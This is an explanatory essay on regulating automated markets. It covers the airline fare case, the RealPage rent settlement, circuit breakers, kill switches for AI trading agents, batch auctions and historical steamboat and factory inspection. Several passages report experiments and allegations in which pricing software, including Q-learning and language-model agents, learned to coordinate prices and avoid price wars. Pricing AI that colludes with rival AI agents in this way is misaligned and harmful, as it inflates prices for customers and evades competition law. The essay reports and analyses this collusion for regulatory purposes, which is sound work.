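In the 1990s, US authorities regained some control over a pricing system that competitors shared. Airlines sent their fares to a jointly owned company, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), whose computers passed them on to travel agents and other airlines. In December 1992, the US Justice Department sued ATP and eight airlines for price fixing.

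An airline could attach a "first ticket date" to a fare, the day sales at that fare would begin. For example, an airline charging $200 could post a $240 fare that would start in two weeks. If its rivals posted the same increase, they could all raise their fares, and if they didn't, the airline could withdraw the new fare before losing any customers. Deseret News reports that the Justice Department called these postings trial balloons and compared the exchanges to the conversations conspirators used to hold by telephone or in hotel rooms.

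United and USAir settled first, agreeing to stop using first ticket dates and to use last ticket dates only to show when a new promotional fare would end, according to the Justice Department. The other six airlines settled in March 1994 on nearly the same terms, although the Justice Department (1994) allowed them to publish last ticket dates in a few more circumstances. The Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994) reports an estimate of up to $1.9 billion in inflated fares between 1988 and 1992, while Deseret News reports one of up to half a billion dollars.

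The settlements left the shared system running but removed a feature that had let airlines signal without risk. An airline that wanted to test a higher fare now had to offer it for sale and risk losing passengers. But airlines could still signal in other ways. According to Air Freight News, Justice Department lawyers alleged about three decades later that airlines were posting fares on the same system and quickly cancelling them to alert one another.

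### RealPage and the rent cases

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In a lawsuit filed in 2024, the Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. Landlords in such an arrangement don't need to contact each other, because each deals only with RealPage. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion, with the software company as the hub.

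RealPage settled in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says the deal prohibits the use of competitively sensitive information to set rents. RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents or train its models on data from active leases. It must also stop the market surveys it used to gather such information, according to ProPublica. The deal includes no financial penalty or admission of guilt.

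A judge approved RealPage's settlement with the US Department of Justice and states in May 2026, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in the headline and preliminary in the summary. Two landlords in the same case, Greystar and LivCor, also settled. The judge approved Greystar's deal in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026) and issued a final judgment on LivCor by 1 July (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

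Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the settlement a sham because landlords can also fix prices using public data. RealPage said the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned, according to Common Dreams. The law firm Taft told landlords they could continue mostly as before. A critic of the settlement and a firm advising landlords both think it changes little, which is a reason to doubt that it will lower rents much.

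California and New York passed broader laws in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price the method recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to bring, because the complaint no longer has to rule out that the firms acted independently. New York's law covers only housing. It applies to software that collects rental data from several landlords and recommends rents, and it treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow those recommendations as parties to an illegal agreement.

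Neither law is limited to confidential data, so both address Hepner's objection. But they are aimed at shared software, so they probably don't cover two shops whose separate programs learned to avoid price wars, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

### Data, software or prices

Limits on data work best when competitors pool information they could not otherwise get. An authority can state the limit precisely and check what data the software receives. The experiments by Keppo and Bichler and their colleagues suggest that restricting information about rivals' actual prices can lower prices, but landlords and petrol stations advertise those prices to customers. A ban on confidential data would not have affected Fish and colleagues' agents, which had only their own results and the prices both sellers charged.

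Authorities could also test the pricing software itself. Clark and Ershov suggest doing this in simulated markets before firms use the programs, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand a suspect program and test it. A tester could force a price cut, as in the experiment, and watch the response. An immediate matching cut proves little, because an honest competitor would make one too. A cut below the rival's price, followed by a joint return to the old high level, is much more suspicious.

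Such a test could miss collusion if it used an unfamiliar opponent, since the Q-learning programs lost most of their coordination against new opponents. A test of a language model would also need the firm's own instructions, data and memory, so the firm has to keep these records and have someone who understands them. A Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues warned companies in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

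The main attraction of rules about prices or profits is that they would apply however the software worked. But an authority would have to know what prices or profits would have been under competition. In the example with an index of 0.8, suppose the authority estimates competitive profit at 16 instead of 10. The index drops to (18 − 16) / (20 − 16) = 0.5, even though customers pay the same prices. A firm could face a penalty because of an estimate it could not have predicted.

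Using prices to decide where to investigate would be more practical. An authority could look for areas where margins rose after every seller adopted pricing software, and then test the programs used there. Clark and Ershov propose starting with a census of the software that petrol stations use, which would also show whether neighbouring stations share a supplier. Germany's price records make such monitoring possible, but they also let each station's software track its rivals' prices. If the authority published prices only after a delay, the software would react more slowly, but drivers would find it harder to choose the cheapest station.

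## Stopping and slowing automated markets

For decades, financial authorities have used stronger measures than delaying the publication of prices. They stop trading when prices fall too far and cut off firms whose software malfunctions. A few exchanges have also changed their rules so that firms gain less from being fastest.

A halt gives people time, which is only one of the five conditions for meaningful oversight. Traders also need to see the waiting orders, cancel their own and place new ones. Brokers need to know whether the firms they deal with can still pay. A firm with faulty software has to find the fault or disconnect the program, and someone has to decide when trading restarts and at what price. If people can't do these things during a 15-minute halt, the same orders arrive when it ends.

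### The bank holiday of March 1933

The US government shut down the country's entire banking system in March 1933, long before software made any of the decisions. The panic that led to this had grown out of a smaller shutdown in Michigan, where the governor closed the state's banks on 14 February to prevent one Detroit bank from failing. According to *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009), this convinced people elsewhere that their own banks were unsafe. In the four weeks to 8 March, the public's cash holdings rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30%.

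At 1 a.m. on 6 March, the new president, Franklin Roosevelt, suspended all banking transactions. Banks could not pay out deposits, make loans or transfer money, and the stock exchanges also closed, as Jabaily explains in *Bank Holiday of 1933*. Roosevelt had planned to reopen the banks after four days but extended the closure to a week.

Officials used the week to sort the banks into three classes: sound banks, weak banks that might reopen after reorganisation, and insolvent banks that would stay shut. Sound banks in the 12 cities with a Federal Reserve Bank could reopen on 13 March, those in about 250 other cities the next day, and the rest from 15 March. About 11,000 of more than 18,000 banks were open within three weeks, according to *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023). Just under 4,000 closed permanently or needed substantial new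 capital before they could reopen.

The public returned two-thirds of the extra cash by the end of March. When the stock market reopened on 15 March, share prices rose 15.34%, a record for a single day.

The inspection can't fully explain this, because nobody could examine thousands of banks properly in a week. Jaremski and colleagues found that larger banks and those with more capital and reserves tended to reopen sooner, but that regulators also let some weak banks open early to restart payments or satisfy politicians. Roosevelt had told listeners that a later opening was no sign of weakness, but depositors evidently didn't believe him. Jaremski and colleagues found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later, and that the late banks' reputations suffered for a decade.

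Silber mainly credits an implicit guarantee. The Emergency Banking Act, passed on 9 March, let the Federal Reserve lend new currency against a bank's assets, and Roosevelt privately promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. Newspapers told readers that the government was in effect guaranteeing deposits in every bank it allowed to reopen. *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2021) instead emphasises supervisors' authority to close banks. Supervisors had identified troubled banks before the holiday but could not close them. Once they could, Roosevelt's claim that the open banks were sound became credible.

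These explanations are compatible, and both fit the contrast with Michigan. Michigan's governor closed the state's banks without the power to guarantee deposits, and people withdrew their money elsewhere. Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, and depositors returned to banks that had official approval and a supply of cash. Some economists think the later devaluation of the dollar did more to end the slump, but it can't easily explain why people queued to return their money on the first morning banks reopened.

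The holiday also shows the harm that stopping payments can do. People struggled to cash their pay cheques, and 28 offenders in a Bronx traffic court served a day in jail rather than spend their cash on fines of $2 to $5. Shops helped by extending credit.

### Planned halts after the crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. The *Brady Report* (1988), produced by a presidential task force, attributed much of the fall's speed to a few large institutions. Some used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells more as prices fall, and assumed they could always find buyers.

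Trading stopped by accident in places that October, when the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system clogged, telephone lines jammed, and some dealers stopped answering. The task force recommended halts that everyone knew about in advance, rather than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

It expected three benefits from such circuit breakers. A pause gives firms time to settle what they owe and check that others are solvent. It also gives exchanges time to publicise an excess of sell orders, which may attract buyers. Finally, if institutions know in advance that a limit will stop them from selling huge amounts in minutes, they are less likely to rely on a strategy that requires it.

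The task force also wanted the markets for shares, options and futures to coordinate their halts. When the New York order system failed, traders could no longer buy cheap index futures and sell the matching shares. The futures market lost these buyers, and its low prices put more pressure on shares.

US exchanges adopted common circuit breakers in 1988 and have revised them several times.

| Rules | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
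|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (then about 12%): 1 hour | 400 points (then about 20%): 2 hours | None |
| In force in October 1997 | 350 points (4.5% that day): 30 minutes | 550 points (7.1% that day): 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours | 30%: rest of the day |
| Since 2012 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

Because the limits were set in points, they became stricter as share prices rose. In the Los Angeles Times' *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility*, Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, said that the halts should not interfere with an orderly market that was falling sharply. They interfered with such a market on 27 October 1997. A 350-point fall in the Dow stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and at 3:30 p.m. the index reached the 550-point limit, which closed the market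 for the day. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) found that the markets had been working well and had not needed a halt. The first halt came after a fall of only 4.5%, and the Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945.

The current thresholds are based on how far the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow, has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% triggers a halt only before 3:25 p.m., so that the market can close normally. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

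### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

A market-wide halt doesn't help when a few shares collapse while the index holds up. US exchanges therefore also use price bands for individual shares, under a plan that regulators approved in 2012, two years after the Flash Crash. The SEC made the plan permanent in 2019 (SEC, 2020).

Shares in most large companies may trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best available price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The range moves with the average, so a share can still fall a long way, but not all at once.

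On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent US share prices down sharply at the opening. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt, but SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses triggered by the price bands in 471 shares and funds.

Exchange-traded funds did worst. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of those shares had not opened or were themselves paused. Each pause followed the rules, but together the delays and pauses left the firms unable to tell what a fund was worth. About a fifth of exchange-traded products lost 20% or more at some point, compared with about a twentieth of ordinary company shares. The exchanges later changed how they set the bands at the opening and how shares resume trading after a pause.

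### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker never tripped between 1997 and 2020, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. It then tripped four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) gives the time of each halt to the second.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Fall by the close |
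|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The halts did not prevent further price falls, but regulators had never intended them to. The Working Group judged that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large investment and trading firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities, so the people who ran and used the system were assessing it. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, similarly found from detailed trading data that, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. It is hard to tell how much the halts contributed, because nobody can observe the same four days without them and central banks were intervening heavily that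 month.

The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. The Working Group considered forbidding halts so early in the day but decided against it.

In March 2020, the limits on US stocks and stock futures did not match, a problem of the kind the Brady task force had warned about. Futures on the S&P 500 trade overnight, and they could fall no more than 5% before the stock market opened. They reached that limit before three of that month's four trading halts, so traders could not see how much further prices would fall. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange has since widened the limit to 7%. It also restarts these futures five minutes before shares resume trading after a 15-minute halt, which gives people a price to refer to while they prepare their orders. The trading firm Optiver points out in *Market-wide circuit breakers*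 that common halt rules still do not apply in US markets outside regular hours.

People also need practice with a mechanism that may go unused for decades. The Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test a year and confirm that they can receive the halt message and send orders afterwards. A later version of the New York Stock Exchange's rule, in a 2022 SEC release, requires the exchange to take part in every industry-wide test and help analyse any real halt.

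### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A circuit breaker could cause the panic it is meant to stop. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today, the index is down 6%, and trading will halt at 7%. The fund may be unable to sell if it waits, so it sells now. That brings the index closer to 7% and gives the next fund more reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China is probably the clearest example. In January 2016 it introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7% a couple of minutes after trading resumed, so the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

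Investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But the speed of the fall after each pause suggests that many were trying to sell before the market closed. On 11 January, with no breaker in force, the index again fell by about 5% but did not go on to lose 7%, which fits this explanation, though one such day is weak evidence.

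The US experience of 1997 looks similar. The President's Working Group thought that fear of an early close might have accelerated the fall in the last 25 minutes of trading. The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, but it also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the remaining session. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.

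An accelerating fall does not prove a magnet effect, because a market that loses 7% within minutes must be falling fast anyway. A better test would compare falls near a threshold with equally steep falls that had no threshold nearby. The 16 March halt is not useful for this test because it came after one second of trading, too soon for people to anticipate it.

The effect probably depends on the design of the circuit breaker. In China the two limits were only two percentage points apart, and an investor who had not sold before the market reached the second could not sell until the next day. In the US the first two limits are now six points apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only 15 minutes. US traders therefore have less reason to rush to sell, though a fall towards 20% might still frighten them.

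### Kill switches and who may use them

A circuit breaker stops everyone because prices have moved, whatever the cause, while a kill switch stops one firm or one system, ideally before prices move much. The firm's own staff can usually act first. European Union rules require firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. The firm's compliance staff must have access to the switch or be able, at any time, to reach someone who does. In the US, brokers must keep automatic limits on the orders they send to an exchange.

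The EU rules also require exchanges to be able to cancel a member firm's orders if the firm asks because its own systems have failed, or if the exchange or a regulator has suspended the firm. The exchange can then act even when the firm's staff are locked out of their own software, as long as someone recognises the problem.

Even with clear instructions, which Knight Capital's staff lacked, a firm may use its switch too late because it bears only part of the losses from a fault. Suppose a firm's staff see odd orders and think there is a 10% chance of a serious fault. Stopping would cost the firm €200,000 in lost business. Letting a real fault run would cost the firm €1 million and other traders €5 million. The firm's expected loss from carrying on is €100,000, so it carries on, although the expected loss to everyone is €600,000. It would stop only if it put the chance of a fault above 20%,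 but the threshold would be about 3.3% if it counted other traders' losses. An exchange or regulator with its own switch can take those losses into account, but it knows less about the software.

A kill switch doesn't undo completed trades, and it can create new risks. A firm that has sold options may buy and sell shares all day to balance the risk. If someone cancels those orders, the firm still has its obligations under the options but loses that protection. Staff who use a kill switch therefore need a plan for the firm's remaining positions.

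In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England suggested that the Bank could use its joint simulations of AI traders to explore whether markets as a whole need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank could also use the simulations to examine whether to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. Breeden did not propose specific rules (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). A few months before the speech, members of parliament had criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for what they called a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly.

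A switch that stopped only the agents running on a faulty model would be less disruptive than closing the market, but harder to build, because the authorities would need to know which orders came from that model. European exchanges already record a code for the algorithm behind each order, but the firm chooses the code, which need not identify the underlying AI model. If many firms used the same model, switching it off would remove buyers as well as sellers and could drain liquidity when traders needed it most.

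The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that some members asked whether a kill switch could accidentally disrupt critical functions, for example by shutting off one system and impeding payments across the financial system. Members also noted that AI agents might act too fast for existing kill switches, circuit breakers and procedures for escalating problems to managers. The consortium is a group of people from banks, technology firms and universities that meets with the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. The minutes record members' opinions, not the Bank's policy.

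In 1933 the government stopped payments on purpose, and shops could lend to customers they knew, whereas an accidental stop would come without a plan for reopening. One answer is to make switches narrower, so that an AI agent could be stopped from placing new orders but still pay for what it has already bought. At the Consortium's June meeting, one of its working groups also favoured a targeted response, according to the Bank of England. It proposed that firms identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, decide the minimum evidence they need to diagnose it, and contain it with predefined controls. Members also discussed switches for AI agents that act for consumers, in case such agents change customers' behaviour on a large scale.

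### Making speed worth less

Halts and kill switches are for emergencies. In the London data, the winner of a race was usually only 5 to 10 microseconds ahead, so a firm that adds a safety check to its trading software still loses races on an ordinary day. Economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed removing most of this penalty with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then fills as many as it can at a single price.

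Suppose that during one interval buyers want 200 shares at up to €10.03 each and another 300 at up to €10.01. Sellers offer 100 shares at €9.99 or more and another 300 at €10.01 or more. At €10.01, buyers want 500 shares and sellers offer 400, so 400 change hands. Only 100 would trade at €10.00, because the other sellers want at least €10.01, and only 200 would trade at €10.02, because the other buyers won't pay that much. The exchange therefore sets the price at €10.01 for everyone, whether their orders arrived at the beginning of the interval or at the end.

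If one firm is faster than another by δ and the interval lasts T, its advantage matters only when news arrives in a window of length δ just before the cut-off. At any other time, both firms get their orders in before the auction, or both miss it. For news that arrives at random, the share is:

δ / T = 100 microseconds / 100 milliseconds = 0.001, or 0.1%

Even in that 0.1% of cases, several fast firms may receive the news in time. On a continuous market, the first of them buys at the outdated price, but in an auction they have to outbid one another, so most of the gain goes to the seller. A safety check that takes 10 microseconds would make a firm late for only 0.01% of news, so firms could run many more such checks.

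Batch auctions every 100 milliseconds would not bring back human approval of each order, since a person takes about twice that long to react to a signal. Even with auctions every five minutes, a firm whose trader needed 30 seconds to approve an order would miss the next auction for 10% of news. Few investors would accept five-minute waits, because they often need to know whether one trade has gone through before they make the next.

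Critics also object that auctions work poorly if only one exchange uses them. While that exchange collects orders, prices on continuous exchanges keep moving, and traders who want certainty trade there instead. Exchanges have little reason to switch to auctions together, since many of them sell fast connections and data feeds to the firms that compete on speed.

Experience with batch auctions is limited. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches for many years, eventually about every five seconds, before moving to continuous trading in March 2020. A simple before-and-after comparison of trading costs would be unreliable because the pandemic disrupted markets that same month. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs auctions of up to 100 milliseconds alongside continuous markets. These auctions grew quickly in 2018, when new EU rules restricted trading on venues that hide orders,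 so many investors may have used them to keep their orders private rather than to protect themselves from faster traders.

An exchange with a speed bump delays orders by a fixed or random amount but still processes them one at a time. The US exchange IEX sends orders through a coil of fibre that adds 350 microseconds. Every trader's messages are delayed equally, so the fastest trader's still arrive first. But IEX receives price changes from other exchanges without this delay, so it can update orders that customers have tied to the market price before a faster trader exploits the old price. Fixed-price orders don't get this protection, because a customer's request to cancel one is delayed too.

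IEX has survived but handles only a small share of US trading. NYSE American, a smaller exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group, copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later.

Other exchanges delay only the orders that would trade immediately, which gives firms that post prices a last chance to withdraw them. Canada's Alpha exchange introduced a delay of this kind in 2015, lasting a random one to three milliseconds. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that it protected firms posting prices on Alpha but reduced liquidity across the Canadian market. Those firms avoided the traders most likely to know something they didn't, and firms posting prices on other exchanges traded with them instead.

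Investors also complain that a one-sided delay can let a price on the screen disappear while their order is waiting. In 2020 the SEC rejected Cboe's plan to add a four-millisecond one-sided delay to one of its US exchanges, because Cboe had not shown that the plan would treat traders fairly.

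## Inspection and approval before a system may run

Halts and kill switches stop software that is already running. A government can also forbid firms to run a system until someone has inspected and approved it. For this to work, the same minimum standard has to apply to every competitor, the inspector's income must not depend on the firm being inspected, and someone needs the power to block any system that fails inspection.

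Suppose two steamboats compete on the same river, each carrying 100 passengers a trip at $5. A properly trained engineer would add $50 to the cost of a trip. If only one owner hires an engineer, that owner has to charge 50 cents more than the rival or accept a lower profit. If the law makes both owners hire one, both can raise their fares by about 50 cents without losing passengers to each other. The passengers then pay for the engineer, and a few may stay at home because of the higher fare. A law requiring loan reviews could likewise relieve the two banks of the pressure to drop theirs.

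Each owner could still save $50 a trip by cheating. A fine after an explosion is a weak deterrent, because the owner may already have lost the boat, their most valuable property. Losing permission to sail is a stronger deterrent. The owner of a boat that makes 60 trips a season would risk $30,000 in fares to save $3,000.

### Two steamboat laws

The United States began with a weak inspection system. In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed its first safety regulation that summer. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine every boiler twice a year. U.S. Congress records show that the law barred inspectors from having any interest in making engines or boilers. But boat owners paid them $5 per inspection, their only income from the job, so a strict inspector could expect to lose business.

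The law did not define a sound boiler and gave inspectors almost no way to stop a boat that failed inspection. It relied mainly on the courts, where an explosion now counted as evidence of negligence and crew members could face manslaughter charges. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports 18 prosecutions and nine convictions in ten years. Most of the convictions led to fines. Between 1841 and 1848, at least 70 explosions killed more than 600 people.

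In 1852 Congress set up a publicly funded inspection service for passenger boats. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, and each district had hull and boiler inspectors who also licensed engineers and pilots, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. Once a year an inspector filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits in this test but does not explode, because water, unlike steam, barely expands when the pressure drops. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, so a boiler run at that limit had to withstand 165 in the test. Each boat also needed a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.

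Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, combined records of boiler explosions on the western rivers, meaning the Mississippi and its tributaries, with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Their yearly figures give these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
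| 1831–38, before the first law took effect | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52, weak law | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60, inspection service | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

The death rate in the table fell by more than 60% after the 1838 law and by 70% after the 1852 law, but boats had been getting safer since the 1820s. After allowing for this trend, the age of the boats and crowding, Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect from the 1838 law. They found that the 1852 law cut both explosions and deaths per mile by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths, depending on the statistical method.

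They also projected the earlier trend forward and estimated that, without the second law, there would have been about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The explosion rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, which suggests that part of the law's effect was to bring forward improvements that would have come later anyway.

Better equipment may explain some of the improvement. In the years just before 1852, many boats got clearer water gauges and pumps that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was at the dock, where most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues checked the timing by testing false dates for the law. The false dates of 1848 and 1850 showed no significant effect, and those of 1854 and 1856 showed a weaker effect than the real date. These results support the view that the law helped, but they can't separate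 its effect from that of everything else that changed in 1852 and 1853.

Boiler explosions on the Mississippi system killed only ten people in 1853, crew included, but 114 in 1854. Enthusiasts for the new steamboat law claimed more than these figures support. One wrote in a letter, published in Scientific American as *The New Steamboat Law*, that no passenger had died on the system in the law's first seven months.

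### Four inspectors for the British mills

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 set a common standard for working hours in textile mills. Laws of 1802 and 1819 had already limited children's hours, but they left enforcement to local magistrates and their appointed visitors, and many owners ignored the limits. The 1833 Act banned most textile mills from employing children under 9. Children aged 9 to 12 could work up to 48 hours a week and had to attend school. Those aged 13 to 17 could work up to 69 hours a week, but not at night.

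Mills could open without approval, but children needed a certificate to work in them. The government also appointed four inspectors, who could enter any mill, question workers and impose fines. There were more than 3,000 mills, so each inspector had roughly 750 to cover, which would have taken two and a half years at one mill every working day. Assistants helped, but most owners could expect to go a long time without a visit.

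The certificates were easy to abuse. England had no national register of births until 1837, so a surgeon judged a child's age by height and appearance. Parents who needed the wages had as much reason to lie as the employer did. A family could also send a tall ten-year-old to the surgeon and give the certificate to a smaller sibling. Some owners worked young people in staggered shifts, called relays, which made it nearly impossible for an inspector to work out how long each one had been at a machine. Many magistrates sympathized with local employers, and fines could cost less than obeying the law.

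Parliament closed these gaps slowly. In 1844 it let inspectors choose the surgeons who issued certificates, required owners to fence off dangerous machinery and limited women's hours. It also cut children's working day to about half but lowered the minimum age to eight in exchange. An 1847 law introduced a ten-hour day for women and teenagers. After a court ruled in 1850 that relays were legal, Parliament fixed the hours between which these workers could be in the mill, so an inspector could check compliance just by looking at the clock.

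Leonard Horner, who inspected mills from 1833 to 1859, mostly in Lancashire, was the most influential of the early inspectors. Martin's *Leonard Horner* credits the first inspectors with making the Act succeed and preparing the way for later ones, without the economic ruin that opponents had predicted. By the early twentieth century, the law covered every manual worker in manufacturing, according to *A History of Factory Legislation*.

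The effect of the 1833 Act is harder to determine than that of the steamboat law. In official returns, children under 13 fell from roughly an eighth of cotton workers in 1835 to about a twentieth in 1838. But a twelve-year-old with a false certificate appeared in the returns as thirteen, so the real fall was probably smaller. There was also already a downward trend, as there was on the rivers. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, finds that the share of children in English cotton mills had fallen significantly before any effective law. The first mills had hired children because adults without factory experience were not very productive, and as the industry grew, more adults had that experience.

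### Disasters, workers and owners

Accidents determined when Congress acted on steamboats. An explosion in 1824 led to a bill that failed. Another in 1830 led the government to pay for experiments on boilers, and the explosion of the Moselle led to the law of 1838. The 1852 Act followed a run of deadly accidents. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the Act passed. Langlois and colleagues count about a third as many deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, but both totals were large enough to alarm voters.

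British mills harmed people more slowly, and it was organised workers who pressed for reform. Committees in the mill towns of Lancashire and Yorkshire, with allies among Tory politicians and clergymen, campaigned for a ten-hour day for everyone. Many campaigners saw the 1833 Act as a defeat because it did not limit adults' hours.

Some owners also wanted regulation. Western steamboat owners supported the 1852 reform partly because the government would take over the cost of inspections, although east coast owners tended to oppose it. Western owners also pushed for licensed engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, since owners could no longer undercut each other by hiring unqualified engineers. It may also have saved owners the cost of training engineers. In return, the owners got rid of the provision that treated an explosion as evidence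 of negligence.

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, applies this kind of reasoning to the British mills and argues that the 1833 Act benefited the owners of large steam-powered ones. A steam engine ran whenever its owner bought coal, but a water wheel stopped in a drought or a flood. Suppose a stream is too low on two days out of six. Before the Act, a water-powered mill could run for 18 hours on each of the other four days, for a total of 72 hours, the same as a steam mill running 12 hours a day for all six. If its younger workers could not work more than 12 hours a day or at night, it could run for only 48 hours. The water mills would then produce less yarn, prices would rise, and the steam mills could gain more from this than the Act cost them.

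An owner may benefit from a law without having caused it. Many large manufacturers fought the Act, and most of them disliked the campaign that led to it. The Act also let water-powered mills make up some of the time they lost, which an owner trying to ruin them would hardly have wanted. Galbi's finding both supports and weakens Marvel's argument. Mills that had already replaced children with adults had little to lose from the law, as the argument requires, but the fewer children the mills employed, the less any limit on children's hours could have hurt their rivals. Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison later proposed that the winners were instead the skilled men who competed with women and children for work. Marvel's argument therefore explains why some owners accepted the law better than it explains why Parliament passed it.

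The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave a much broader explanation in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that each expansion of the market leads society to protect itself, a pattern he called the "double movement". People do not produce labour, land and money in order to sell them, and he thought a society that left all three entirely to market prices would destroy itself. Governments of very different politics passed similar factory laws, which Polanyi took as evidence that they were responding to real damage rather than to one party's ideas.

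The factory laws fit this account fairly well, since their supporters had little in common except alarm at what the mills were doing. The steamboat law of 1852 also won votes from both parties. But Polanyi's theory doesn't predict how long protection will take or whether it will work. Britain had factory laws for three decades, and the United States had a steamboat law for 14 years, before either had inspectors who could enforce them. Reform eventually succeeded in both cases, so testing the theory would require looking just as hard for dangers that societies put up with. In both cases, some conditions were also improving before there was any effective law, as boats were getting safer and mills were employing a smaller share of children.

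### Approval rules in automated finance

Modern financial rules also set common standards, but they leave most of the inspecting to the firm.

The US market access rule requires brokers that send orders to an exchange, for themselves or their customers, to check every order automatically against set limits before it reaches the market. If a broker lets a customer have up to $50 million in open orders and the customer's program has reached $49.5 million, the broker's system must reject a further order for $1 million. The system must also block orders from anyone who isn't authorised to trade and orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders priced far from the market. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, so a customer can't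 switch them off to save time.

Once trading starts, the broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker reviews its controls every year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply. The SEC estimates that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on this, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. With equipment, the annual cost comes to about $92,000 per broker and $46 million for the industry. Knight Capital lost about $460 million, ten times that industry total, in 45 minutes.

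Knight was subject to this rule when its software failed, and no inspector had checked its servers that morning. The rule depends on brokers to set sensible limits and test them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists problems that its examiners have found. Some firms had not set their own thresholds, and some had no record of which systems their annual review had covered.

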